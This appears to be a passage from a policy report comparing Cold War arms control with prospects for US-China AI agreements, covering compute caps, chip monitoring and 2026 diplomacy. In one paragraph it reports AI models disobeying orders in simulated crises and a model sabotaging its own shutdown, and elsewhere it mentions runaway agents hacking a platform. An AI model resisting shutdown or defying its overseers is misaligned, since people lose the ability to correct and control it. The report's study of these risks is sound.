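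The superpowers also had to work together. If the United States had pressed its own allies to give up the bomb while the Soviet Union helped its clients to get one, the Soviet Union would have gained an advantage over the United States. Coe and Vaynman call this cooperation "collusion" because the two governments reached their understanding privately, sometimes disguised it, and acted against the interests of other states. They collected data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or broke it, and the data supported their model's predictions. They conclude, contrary to earlier studies, that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

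An example of such collusion came in August 1977, when the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert. American intelligence confirmed the report, Western governments pressured South Africa, and the test did not take place.

Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers could have promoted a non-proliferation treaty in the 1950s, but each still saw advantages in letting certain allies have the bomb. In their account, the superpowers changed their minds after France and China had acquired nuclear weapons and become much harder to manage. The historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts this in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017). He thinks Moscow cared mainly about West Germany, and that Washington gave up sharing nuclear weapons with its allies because the Soviet Union could now strike American cities. *Into the bargain*,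 a doctoral dissertation on the treaty's negotiation, disputes explanations based on superpower dominance or détente altogether.

Nuti also points out that both superpowers made exceptions. The Soviet Union did not criticise India's first nuclear test in 1974, partly because India could help balance China. After the invasion of Afghanistan, the United States needed Pakistan's help and played down its objections to the Pakistani nuclear programme. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, said that "we will now set that aside for the time being". These exceptions suggest the collusion was less consistent than the model implies, but they do not show it was unimportant.

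Poor US-Soviet relations delayed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but did not stop it. The US Senate cancelled its vote after the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, according to the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States*. The Nixon administration revived the treaty, and it entered into force in 1970.

Inspections under the treaty have a mixed record. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the original system focused on plants that states declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. After Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, many states accepted stronger rules that make it easier to investigate undeclared sites. Baker knows of no major failure where those rules apply.

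### Were these measures too cheap to count?

A defender of the low-value argument can reply that these measures required the superpowers to give up little. The hotline needed only some equipment and staff, and the Incidents at Sea Agreement did not affect the size or weapons of either fleet. Governments usually left out measures that might have restricted something important, such as submarine operations. If rivals cooperate only when they have to give up little, these cases are consistent with the idea that they protect whatever they value most.

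The low-value argument, as usually stated, is only about limiting weapons. Its strong form may still be wrong, but a hotline doesn't refute it, because a hotline leaves arsenals intact. Such measures do count against the broader claim that rivals can't cooperate at all over a technology that matters to their power. Rivals gave up little by agreeing to these measures, even though the weapons were extremely valuable. The same would be true of a communication channel between the United States and China on AI.

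The Non-Proliferation Treaty involved real sacrifices. The United States had to abandon plans for a nuclear force shared with its European allies, and it later put heavy pressure on friendly governments such as South Korea and Taiwan to stop their nuclear programmes. Both superpowers accepted sacrifices like these because nuclear weapons were so powerful. If the bomb had been of little military use, they would have had much less reason to care who else got it. High military value can therefore help rivals cooperate to deny a weapon to others, which is roughly the reverse of the low-value argument about giving weapons up.

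Such cooperation can still break down. The Belfer Center's *Report of the Task Force on Nuclear Proliferation and U.S. National Security* (2025) warns that the American consensus on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons seems to be weakening. Chevreuil (2026) describes a renewed debate in Washington about letting friendly countries acquire nuclear weapons, although Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official who had discussed the idea before taking office, now says the United States would "strenuously oppose" it. Rivalry has also stopped official US-Chinese work on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), a non-governmental organisation that works on nuclear risks. Experts from both countries met in July 2026 at a training centre outside Beijing that the two governments had jointly opened ten years earlier, but the meeting was not part of an official programme.

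## Whether AI's military and economic weight rules out agreement

Many people who write about artificial intelligence draw a pessimistic conclusion from the Cold War record. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. Rivals limit only what they can spare.
2. AI is central to both military and economic power, so no great power can spare it.
3. Rivals will therefore not agree to limit AI.

AI's economic value makes the argument that agreement is impossible stronger for AI than for nuclear weapons. A country that gave up nuclear weapons could still prosper, but one that gave up AI would fall behind commercially as well as militarily.

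### The best case for pessimism

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that because several governments regard advanced AI as an essential strategic good, the chance that a treaty will restrain the most advanced work of authoritarian states is "essentially zero". They also call AI arms control a category error, because treaties count and cap weapons, whereas the same AI model can draft both a legal brief and a fraudulent e-mail campaign. They expect China to sign an agreement and cheat. They propose instead that the United States and its allies deny China advanced chips, chipmaking tools and skilled people.

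James Lewis is pessimistic for other reasons. In an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, he calls proposals for an international agreement "premature". He thinks an agreement needs a shared sense of danger, a shared wish to deal with it and few participants. The Cuban missile crisis created the first two for nuclear weapons, but China seems to believe it can manage the risks of AI without slowing down. His argument doesn't depend on AI being too valuable to limit, so it supports the pessimists' conclusion more than their reasoning.

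The most systematic comparison is Dasdan's, first posted in December 2025 and revised in November 2026. The table condenses his ratings.

| Dimension | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Limited | High | Extreme |
| Motives for development | Mainly military | Mainly military | Military and economic |
| Separating civilian from military work | Partly possible | Partly possible | Not possible |
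| Verification | Inspections for chemical, none for biological | Materials are observable | Software is hard to observe, large-scale computing less so |
| Effect on reputation | Strong taboo | Stigma and prestige | Prestige |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | Partial | None |
| Barriers to entry | Moderate | Very high | High for the best models, lower for copying them |
| Time available to agree | Decades | Decades | Possibly much less |

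Dasdan says that these are his own qualitative assessments and that the entry on time is a conjecture. The first three dimensions also overlap because each partly reflects AI's usefulness to civilians, so the eight rows aren't eight separate reasons for pessimism. The historical columns also overstate past success a little, since they count biological weapons as a case of successful coordination even though the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing the BWC.

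A bigger difficulty is that the rating in the last column covers AI as a whole. AI may have no substitute across an entire economy, but many individual tasks can be done without it. For example, a human officer can decide whether to launch a missile.

### How central AI has become

Recent events support the claim that AI matters a great deal to armed forces. In September 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the country's twelfth combatant command, a headquarters that directs military operations (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). It will develop autonomous and robotic systems across the services and is due to start in late 2027 (Trevithick, 2026, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*). Two months after the announcement, the Pentagon was already setting deadlines for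 the work (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026, according to AsiaOne, which suggests that it considers them important. But export controls keep a technology from other countries without limiting it at home, so the proposal is little evidence of whether China would accept limits on its own AI.

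The war in Ukraine offers evidence from combat. According to figures Dasdan cites, Ukraine made about 2.2 million drones in 2024 and was forecast to make more than 4.5 million in 2025. Most have a human pilot, but by one account about nine in ten strikes with exploding drones fail because of jamming or because the target is out of range. This gives both sides a strong reason to let drones steer themselves. By late 2025, some Ukrainian drones could lock on to a target, then pursue and hit it without further human help.

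AI's value in a war between nuclear powers is less certain. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even AI as capable as humans at most tasks would not let a country disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival. Nobody could test such an attack in advance, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons and keep its systems off networks. If Fearon is right, some of AI's supposed military value is illusory. Karl Mueller adds in the same collection that this may not matter much, because governments act on what they believe a technology can do.

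### A central technology with dispensable uses

The second step of the pessimistic inference extends a claim about AI in general to every use of it. Electricity and chemistry are also central to military and economic power, and no state would give up either. Yet nearly every state has given up chemical weapons and lets inspectors into civilian chemical plants to verify this.

Scharre and Lamberth think a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible, partly because nobody could say what it covered. Armed forces also want AI for many tasks that don't involve weapons, such as predicting when engines will fail or sorting photographs. A rule of "no AI" would resemble a late nineteenth-century promise to fight without any industrial products. But states of that period did try to limit particular ones, such as submarines, gas and exploding bullets, and some of those limits held. Scharre and Lamberth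 conclude that states might agree to limit particular uses of AI that look especially dangerous.

This answers the claim that AI's importance rules out every agreement, but states might still agree to restrict only the uses they care least about, as they did with weapons on the seabed. Even a narrow agreement also requires each state to be able to tell whether its rival is complying.

### Telling military AI from civilian AI

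AI is a poor candidate for arms control on both of Vaynman and Volpe's variables. Military AI is hard to distinguish from civilian AI because the difference may lie in code that outsiders cannot see. AI is also becoming part of many other military and civilian systems, so an inspector who examined it could learn about those systems too. In their chapter for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe use this risk to explain why they reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspecting a nuclear power station reveals little about a country's tanks and aircraft, whereas checking an advanced AI model would probably mean seeing its algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it.

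Vaynman and Volpe also expect AI to make other weapons harder to recognise. A warship without a crew needs no living quarters, so a cargo vessel with AI navigation and hidden missile launchers might look like any other merchant ship. They don't think this is inevitable, though. In the 1960s, American and Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used similar launch sites. By the 1970s, the two countries had put their missiles in remote underground silos to protect them, which also made the missiles easy to tell apart from space rockets. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that the leading states and companies could form an "AI cartel" and agree to build military AI with separate hardware or recognisable markers. A government that wanted to hide its weapons would have little reason to comply, but they argue that the leaders share an interest in seeing what their rivals are doing.

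Scharre and Lamberth look for limits that would not require anyone to read a rival's software, which the owner can change as soon as inspectors leave. States could instead base limits on features that outsiders can see. If they feared swarms of small autonomous drones, they could ban all small armed drones, including those with human pilots. The INF Treaty similarly banned conventional missiles along with nuclear ones. States could also regulate conduct, such as how close an uncrewed ship may come to another vessel. Vaynman and Volpe favour this approach in their 2023 article, but they admit that a state can respond only after the damage is done.

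### Counting chips

A limit on training, in which developers use large numbers of specialised chips to create a model, avoids part of this problem. If the limit covers civilian and military models alike, inspectors need to know only how much computing went into a model, not what it is for. The drawback is a heavy cost to the civilian economy, as there would have been with a ban on all motor vehicles between the wars.

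In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) describes how such a limit could work. States would ban training above a set amount of computing, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. People could keep using existing models. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants to limit training rather than use because use is much harder to limit. A leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and no state could prove that it had deleted every copy.

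In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the task of accounting for a rival's AI chips into monitoring known data centres, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They think the first two are manageable. A Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors, only three firms make the memory these chips need, and one Dutch firm makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Finding hidden chips is the weak point, and the table gives their estimates of how many a rival could hide, in units of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

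| Size of site | Power use | What an outsider could notice |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment far too large for an ordinary building of that size |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 megawatts | Almost nothing, since everything fits in a 12-metre container |

Satellites can find most of the largest data centres if nobody is hiding them. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. But Koopmanschap and Barten admit that their threshold rests on this single analysis, and that a determined government might conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They think roughly a million of the world's 20 million or so advanced AI chips may have no traceable owner, which would be enough for ten secret sites of 100,000 chips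 each.

Improvements in training methods make the problem worse. Barnett quotes estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. If a dangerous model now takes 100,000 chips to train, an equivalent would take only 10,000 after about two years at the slower rate, or after about seven months at the faster rate. Satellites would then start to miss the training sites. A limit on training would therefore keep working only if the restrictions on research also worked, and these are harder to verify.

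States also don't agree on where a limit should be. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that would ban training above totals ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. This supports Lewis's complaint that nobody yet understands AI well enough to set lasting thresholds.

The transparency–security trade-off applies to data centres too. Barnett expects governments to resist opening military ones. Koopmanschap and Barten don't consider how the United States and China would check each other. Some researchers are working on less revealing forms of inspection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) examines devices on the chips, taps on the cables between them, and rerunning parts of the work an owner has declared. The scanner at Votkinsk had a similar aim, but it relied on a physical difference between two missiles. *AI Researchers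 Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that no comparable measurement can show what an AI model will do.

Dodge and Hochberg's policy weakens their claim that verification is almost impossible. They say that chips and computing time are not open to inspection, but they want the United States to control who gets the chips. Verification and control of chip sales both depend on a concentrated supply chain and on catching smugglers. However, the United States does not need China's consent to withhold chips, whereas inspectors would need it to work in China.

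### What an uncontrollable system is worth

Experiments give some reason to doubt the pessimistic inference's assumption that whoever builds the most powerful AI will be able to use it. Fujimoto and Benz describe studies in which language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five models in the first study tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and a few runs ended in nuclear attacks. In a later study of 12 models, some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Dodge and Hochberg mention a 2025 test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, despite being told to allow it. The settings were artificial and the models are now old, so these figures are weak evidence of how often a current military system would disobey.

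A weapon that its owner may not be able to control is worth less, just as a biological weapon is worth less if it may infect the attacker. Dasdan goes further, arguing that the winner of an AI race would suffer along with everyone else if it lost control of its system, so winning could have negative value.

A simple example shows the effect on cooperation. Two rivals each choose whether to race or hold back. Winning the race alone has a payoff of 30, losing it has a payoff of −30, and a tie has a payoff of 0. If either rival races, there is some chance of a catastrophe that gives each side a payoff of −100 instead.

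| Chance of catastrophe | Only we race | Both hold back | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 | 0 | −10 | −37 |
| 30% | −9 | 0 | −30 | −51 |

When the risk is 10 per cent, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if they both held back. When it is 30 per cent, each prefers to hold back if it expects the other to, and to race if it doesn't. The change comes at about 23 per cent. Above that, the rivals mainly need reassurance about each other, which verification can provide. Dasdan thinks racing is probably the better choice for each side whatever the other does, but he acknowledges that other researchers see the race as a problem of trust.

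Agreement depends on the risk that governments perceive. A government that puts the danger at 10 per cent will race even if the true figure is 30. The danger may also fall as developers learn to control their systems, which would make AI more valuable and agreement harder.

### Four possible agreements

Four agreements that people have discussed show that the prospects for agreement depend heavily on which use of AI would be limited. The ratings are rough judgements. "Military value" means what a state would lose by accepting the limit.

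| Agreement | Military value | Economic cost | Ease of verification | Shared danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI control over nuclear launches | Low | Almost none | Very poor | Very high |
| No AI help with biological weapons | Low for nuclear powers | Moderate | Poor | High, mainly from terrorists and smaller states |
| Limits on autonomous weapons | High and rising | Low | Poor for software, better for visible features | Moderate |
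| A cap on training the most capable models | Potentially very high | Very high | Fair for large sites, but worsening | Possibly the highest, but disputed |

Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions would require little sacrifice, because people can make those decisions and a government has good reason not to delegate them. It may be hard to define where AI's role in a decision begins, however. Fujimoto and Benz note that the Pentagon's plans for AI-assisted command systems include nuclear command, and a president who relies on a computer's summary of an attack has handed over part of the decision. Scharre and Lamberth doubt that a rival could observe a violation. That might not matter, though, because a state would gain so little by cheating.

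In an agreement on biological weapons, states could promise not to use AI to develop them, which Lewis suggests adding to the BWC. States could also require companies to stop their models from helping anyone make such weapons. Fearon considers the spread of weapons of mass destruction to individuals and small groups a greater danger than AI-driven war between great powers, so the leading states would have the same kind of shared interest that produced the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Lewis is less worried because AI makes biological weapons easier to design but no easier to use. The restrictions would somewhat hinder medical research, which uses similar models. They would also do little about a government that cheated as the Soviet Union did.

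Autonomous weapons look much less promising as a subject for agreement. Armed forces are already starting to depend on them, and a software update can turn a piloted drone into an autonomous one. A ban on all small armed drones would be easier to verify, but few armies would accept it after seeing how drones have been used in Ukraine. Rules of conduct for uncrewed ships and aircraft seem more realistic because, like the Incidents at Sea Agreement, they would not restrict the weapons themselves.

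Of the four, a cap on training would require the greatest sacrifice and is also the easiest to verify, at least for now. The three positions differ most sharply on it.

| Agreement | Low-value argument, strong form | Verification argument | Shared danger and political relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launches | Possible | Possible without checks, since cheating gains little | Schelling: likely. Gray: possible but unimportant |
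| Biological weapons | Possible if both sides think them of little use | Possible only if cheating gains little | Schelling: likely if both fear the spread of such weapons. Gray: possible but unimportant |
| Autonomous weapons | No agreement | Possible for visible features or conduct, unlikely for software | Schelling: rules to prevent accidental clashes. Gray: nothing important until hostility eases |
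| Training cap | No agreement | Possible while large sites are easy to find and inspections reveal little else | Schelling: possible if both fear losing control. Gray: no agreement until hostility eases |

If the United States and China agreed only on nuclear launches and biological weapons, all three positions could explain the agreement. A verified cap on training would be hard to reconcile with the strong form of the low-value argument, unless the two governments had first decided that the most capable models were not worth having.

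## What the United States, China and others have agreed on AI so far

When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). The United States and China have since agreed to hold talks about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. They have not agreed to any limit on how powerful their AI can become.

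The 2024 statement required very little of either side. Neither government had shown any public sign of wanting a computer to decide on a nuclear strike, and neither can see how the other would decide. The statement also doesn't mention software that warns of an attack or recommends a response. Lonergan thinks that using AI in the armed forces and their decision-making creates new risks even if people still give the final order.

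### The Beijing summit and the September talks

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. A few days later the Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and Xi Jinping had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The announcement gave no date or agenda for the talks.

American analysts were not very impressed by the summit. The Heritage Foundation, in *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), counted few major new deals and expected future meetings to manage tensions without resolving the main conflicts. The two leaders had also endorsed a relationship of "strategic stability", but Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, found from the two governments' accounts that they meant different things by it. She called this a "mutually useful ambiguity".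 Governments can agree more easily on a phrase that each can interpret as it likes, but such a phrase does little to restrain them.

The AI talks began on 20 September in New York, where the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng. The American side proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. It kept US export controls on AI chips out of the discussion, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

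China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials had met once before to discuss AI, in Geneva in May 2024, when Biden was president. The choice of negotiators may matter. Naval officers negotiated much of the Incidents at Sea Agreement and ran its annual reviews, whereas a finance minister and a vice premier responsible for trade have less direct knowledge of how armed forces use AI.

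Bessent told CNBC that he wanted to start discussing protocols for runaway AI agents and non-state attackers, according to a Hong Kong news report, 信報財經新聞's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. In the same interview, he blamed OpenAI's management for an incident in which out-of-control AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An attack like that could easily cross a border, and the targeted country might mistake it for a deliberate act by the other government.

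### The Washington summit

Xi came to Washington later that week. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (Korea Times, 2026) quotes the White House's list of results, including a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI. The next exchange was due by November. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (Xinhua, 2026) reported the same two commitments.

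The two governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

Like the Cold War hotline, which placed no limits on nuclear weapons, the incident channel places none on either country's AI programme. By mid-November neither government had explained publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The 1971 US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents at least listed the events that each side had to report.

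Using the channel could also be risky. A government that reports a runaway model may have to reveal what the model can do and which safeguards failed, and a rival could exploit both. This is a small version of the transparency–security trade-off, and it gives governments a reason to report only incidents that the other side is likely to discover anyway.

### The November round in Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next round to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that Americans should have "no illusions" about their differences with China.

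Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which sounded like a new commitment (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also described the agreement more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

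The first version would rule out a drone that chooses and attacks a target by itself. The second might allow thousands of such drones, as long as an officer had ordered the operation. Armed forces would give up a lot under the first version and almost nothing under the second, since few commanders want a computer to start a war.

Chinese accounts of the meeting don't settle which version is right. Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, reports that Xi called for both countries to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Neither that report nor the longer Chinese-language account that 杨 and 王 (2026) wrote for the state news agency, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, mentions a pledge on military decisions. China may have agreed to what Bessent described and chosen not to publicise it, or Bessent may have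 read a specific promise into a general remark. More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the pledge would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

It is also unclear whether officials compared testing methods as planned. Bessent's interview and the Chinese accounts cover the presidents' meeting and don't mention a separate session on AI.

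Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the military pledge. He may be right, because a promise to keep people in charge, unlike a limit on training, doesn't require either country to slow down.

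### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

Governments have gone further in discussing limits on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. They have debated such limits for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which states also used to ban blinding lasers in 1995. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

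Before the parties met in Geneva in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons within a year. More than 100 states wanted some kind of new law. The attempt failed on 21 November, after an all-night session could not overcome Russian objections. These details come from the Guardian's reporting, which Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) summarises.

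The parties instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They did not decide whether it would be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement", though she accepted that people could view it more negatively. Ziegler (2026) was less generous in the title *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

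ABC News reported that Russia was the main obstacle, but that activists also accused the United States of blocking stronger language. The New Indian Express reported in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that most states favoured binding rules, but that countries with the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant.

That division roughly fits the low-value argument. States that expect to rely on autonomous weapons don't want to lose them, while many others would give up little. But Geneva is a poor test of what most military powers would accept, because under the consensus rule a single determined opponent can block an agreement. Russia is also fighting a war in Ukraine that depends heavily on drones, and its relations with most of Europe are very poor. We can't tell from one vote how much of its resistance comes from the weapons' value and how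 much from hostility.

### What the parties gave up

The table sets out what each commitment required. The entries are judgements based on the terms that governments have made public.

| Commitment | What the parties gave up | Can others check compliance? | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use, 2024 | Nothing that either had shown signs of wanting | No | AI that warns of attacks or advises leaders |
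| US–Chinese dialogue, May and September 2026 | Officials' time | Only whether the talks take place | Chip export controls and any limit on models |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Some secrecy, if they use it | Only if an unreported incident comes to light | A public list of incidents to report |
| Human involvement in military action, November 2026, as Bessent describes it | Little, unless it covers individual drone attacks | No | Definitions of "major" and "involved" |
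| Geneva decision, November 2026 | Nothing yet | Nothing to check yet | Legal status and the rules themselves |

None of the US–Chinese commitments has an enforcement or verification mechanism. Lonergan therefore calls the September agreements confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Such measures are voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and avoid escalating by accident. She also points out that the agreements would not slow either country's work on AI or change the balance of power between them.

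### What people expect next

Optimists argue that regular talks make larger agreements easier. Kelly and colleagues argue that Washington and Beijing need to start talking regularly before the first AI crisis, because otherwise officials who have never met would have to interpret each other's warnings. Analysts quoted by CBS News thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating. After the Beijing summit, Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising".

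Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an article by Gilad Abiri, suggests that the United States and China next discuss what developers must do before they release an AI system. An agreement on this would require more of both governments than anything they have agreed so far, because they would have to impose duties on their own companies. It might also be partly verifiable, because each government could test the other country's models once they were public, even though it could not easily watch the developers at work. Testing would not cover models that a company or an army kept to itself, which may be the most dangerous.

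Sceptics see little reason to expect anything binding. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) warns that the new chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington could strain relations again. Beatrice Fihn, head of the advocacy group Lex International, said that the Geneva decision meant "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, complained that states would spend a fourteenth year talking while the weapons were already in use.

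Lonergan's position is in between. She thinks both countries feel torn between intense competition over AI and real concern about its risks. China's government warned in a 2021 paper on military AI that the technology could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and escalate conflicts, and Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins". A government can easily hold both beliefs, and one that did would want a way to prevent accidents but would be reluctant to accept limits that might make it lose the lead. The agreements between the United States and China so far broadly fit that description.

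### Three explanations for the same record

The strong form of the low-value argument fits these events, since neither country has limited anything it seems to value highly. But most of the commitments are safety measures, and the argument barely applies to those. The lack of a cap on training is only weak evidence for the argument, because neither government is publicly known to have proposed one to the other.

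The verification argument is also consistent with the record, since none of the US–Chinese commitments requires a government to let in inspectors. However, no public account of the talks describes a dispute over inspections like those in the Cold War missile negotiations. This could mean either that officials avoided the subject because they knew they could not agree on how to check a limit, or that they did not want a limit in the first place.

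The timing gives some support to the political explanation, since the dialogue and the incident channel came in a year when Trump and Xi met three times and planned a fourth meeting for December. But Biden and Xi agreed on the nuclear statement when relations were less warm, and the warmer relations of 2026 have produced no limits. Gray would say that the rivalry is still too strong for an important agreement. Schelling would point out that the two governments have concentrated on accidents and loss of control, where their common interest is clearest.

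Two years of statements and promises are not enough to decide between these explanations. We can't tell from Cold War history how long to wait, either. The superpowers signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty less than two months after they agreed on the hotline, but took almost nine years to sign SALT I. A proposal to cap training would be much more informative, especially if the two governments agreed on how to verify a cap and one of them still refused it.
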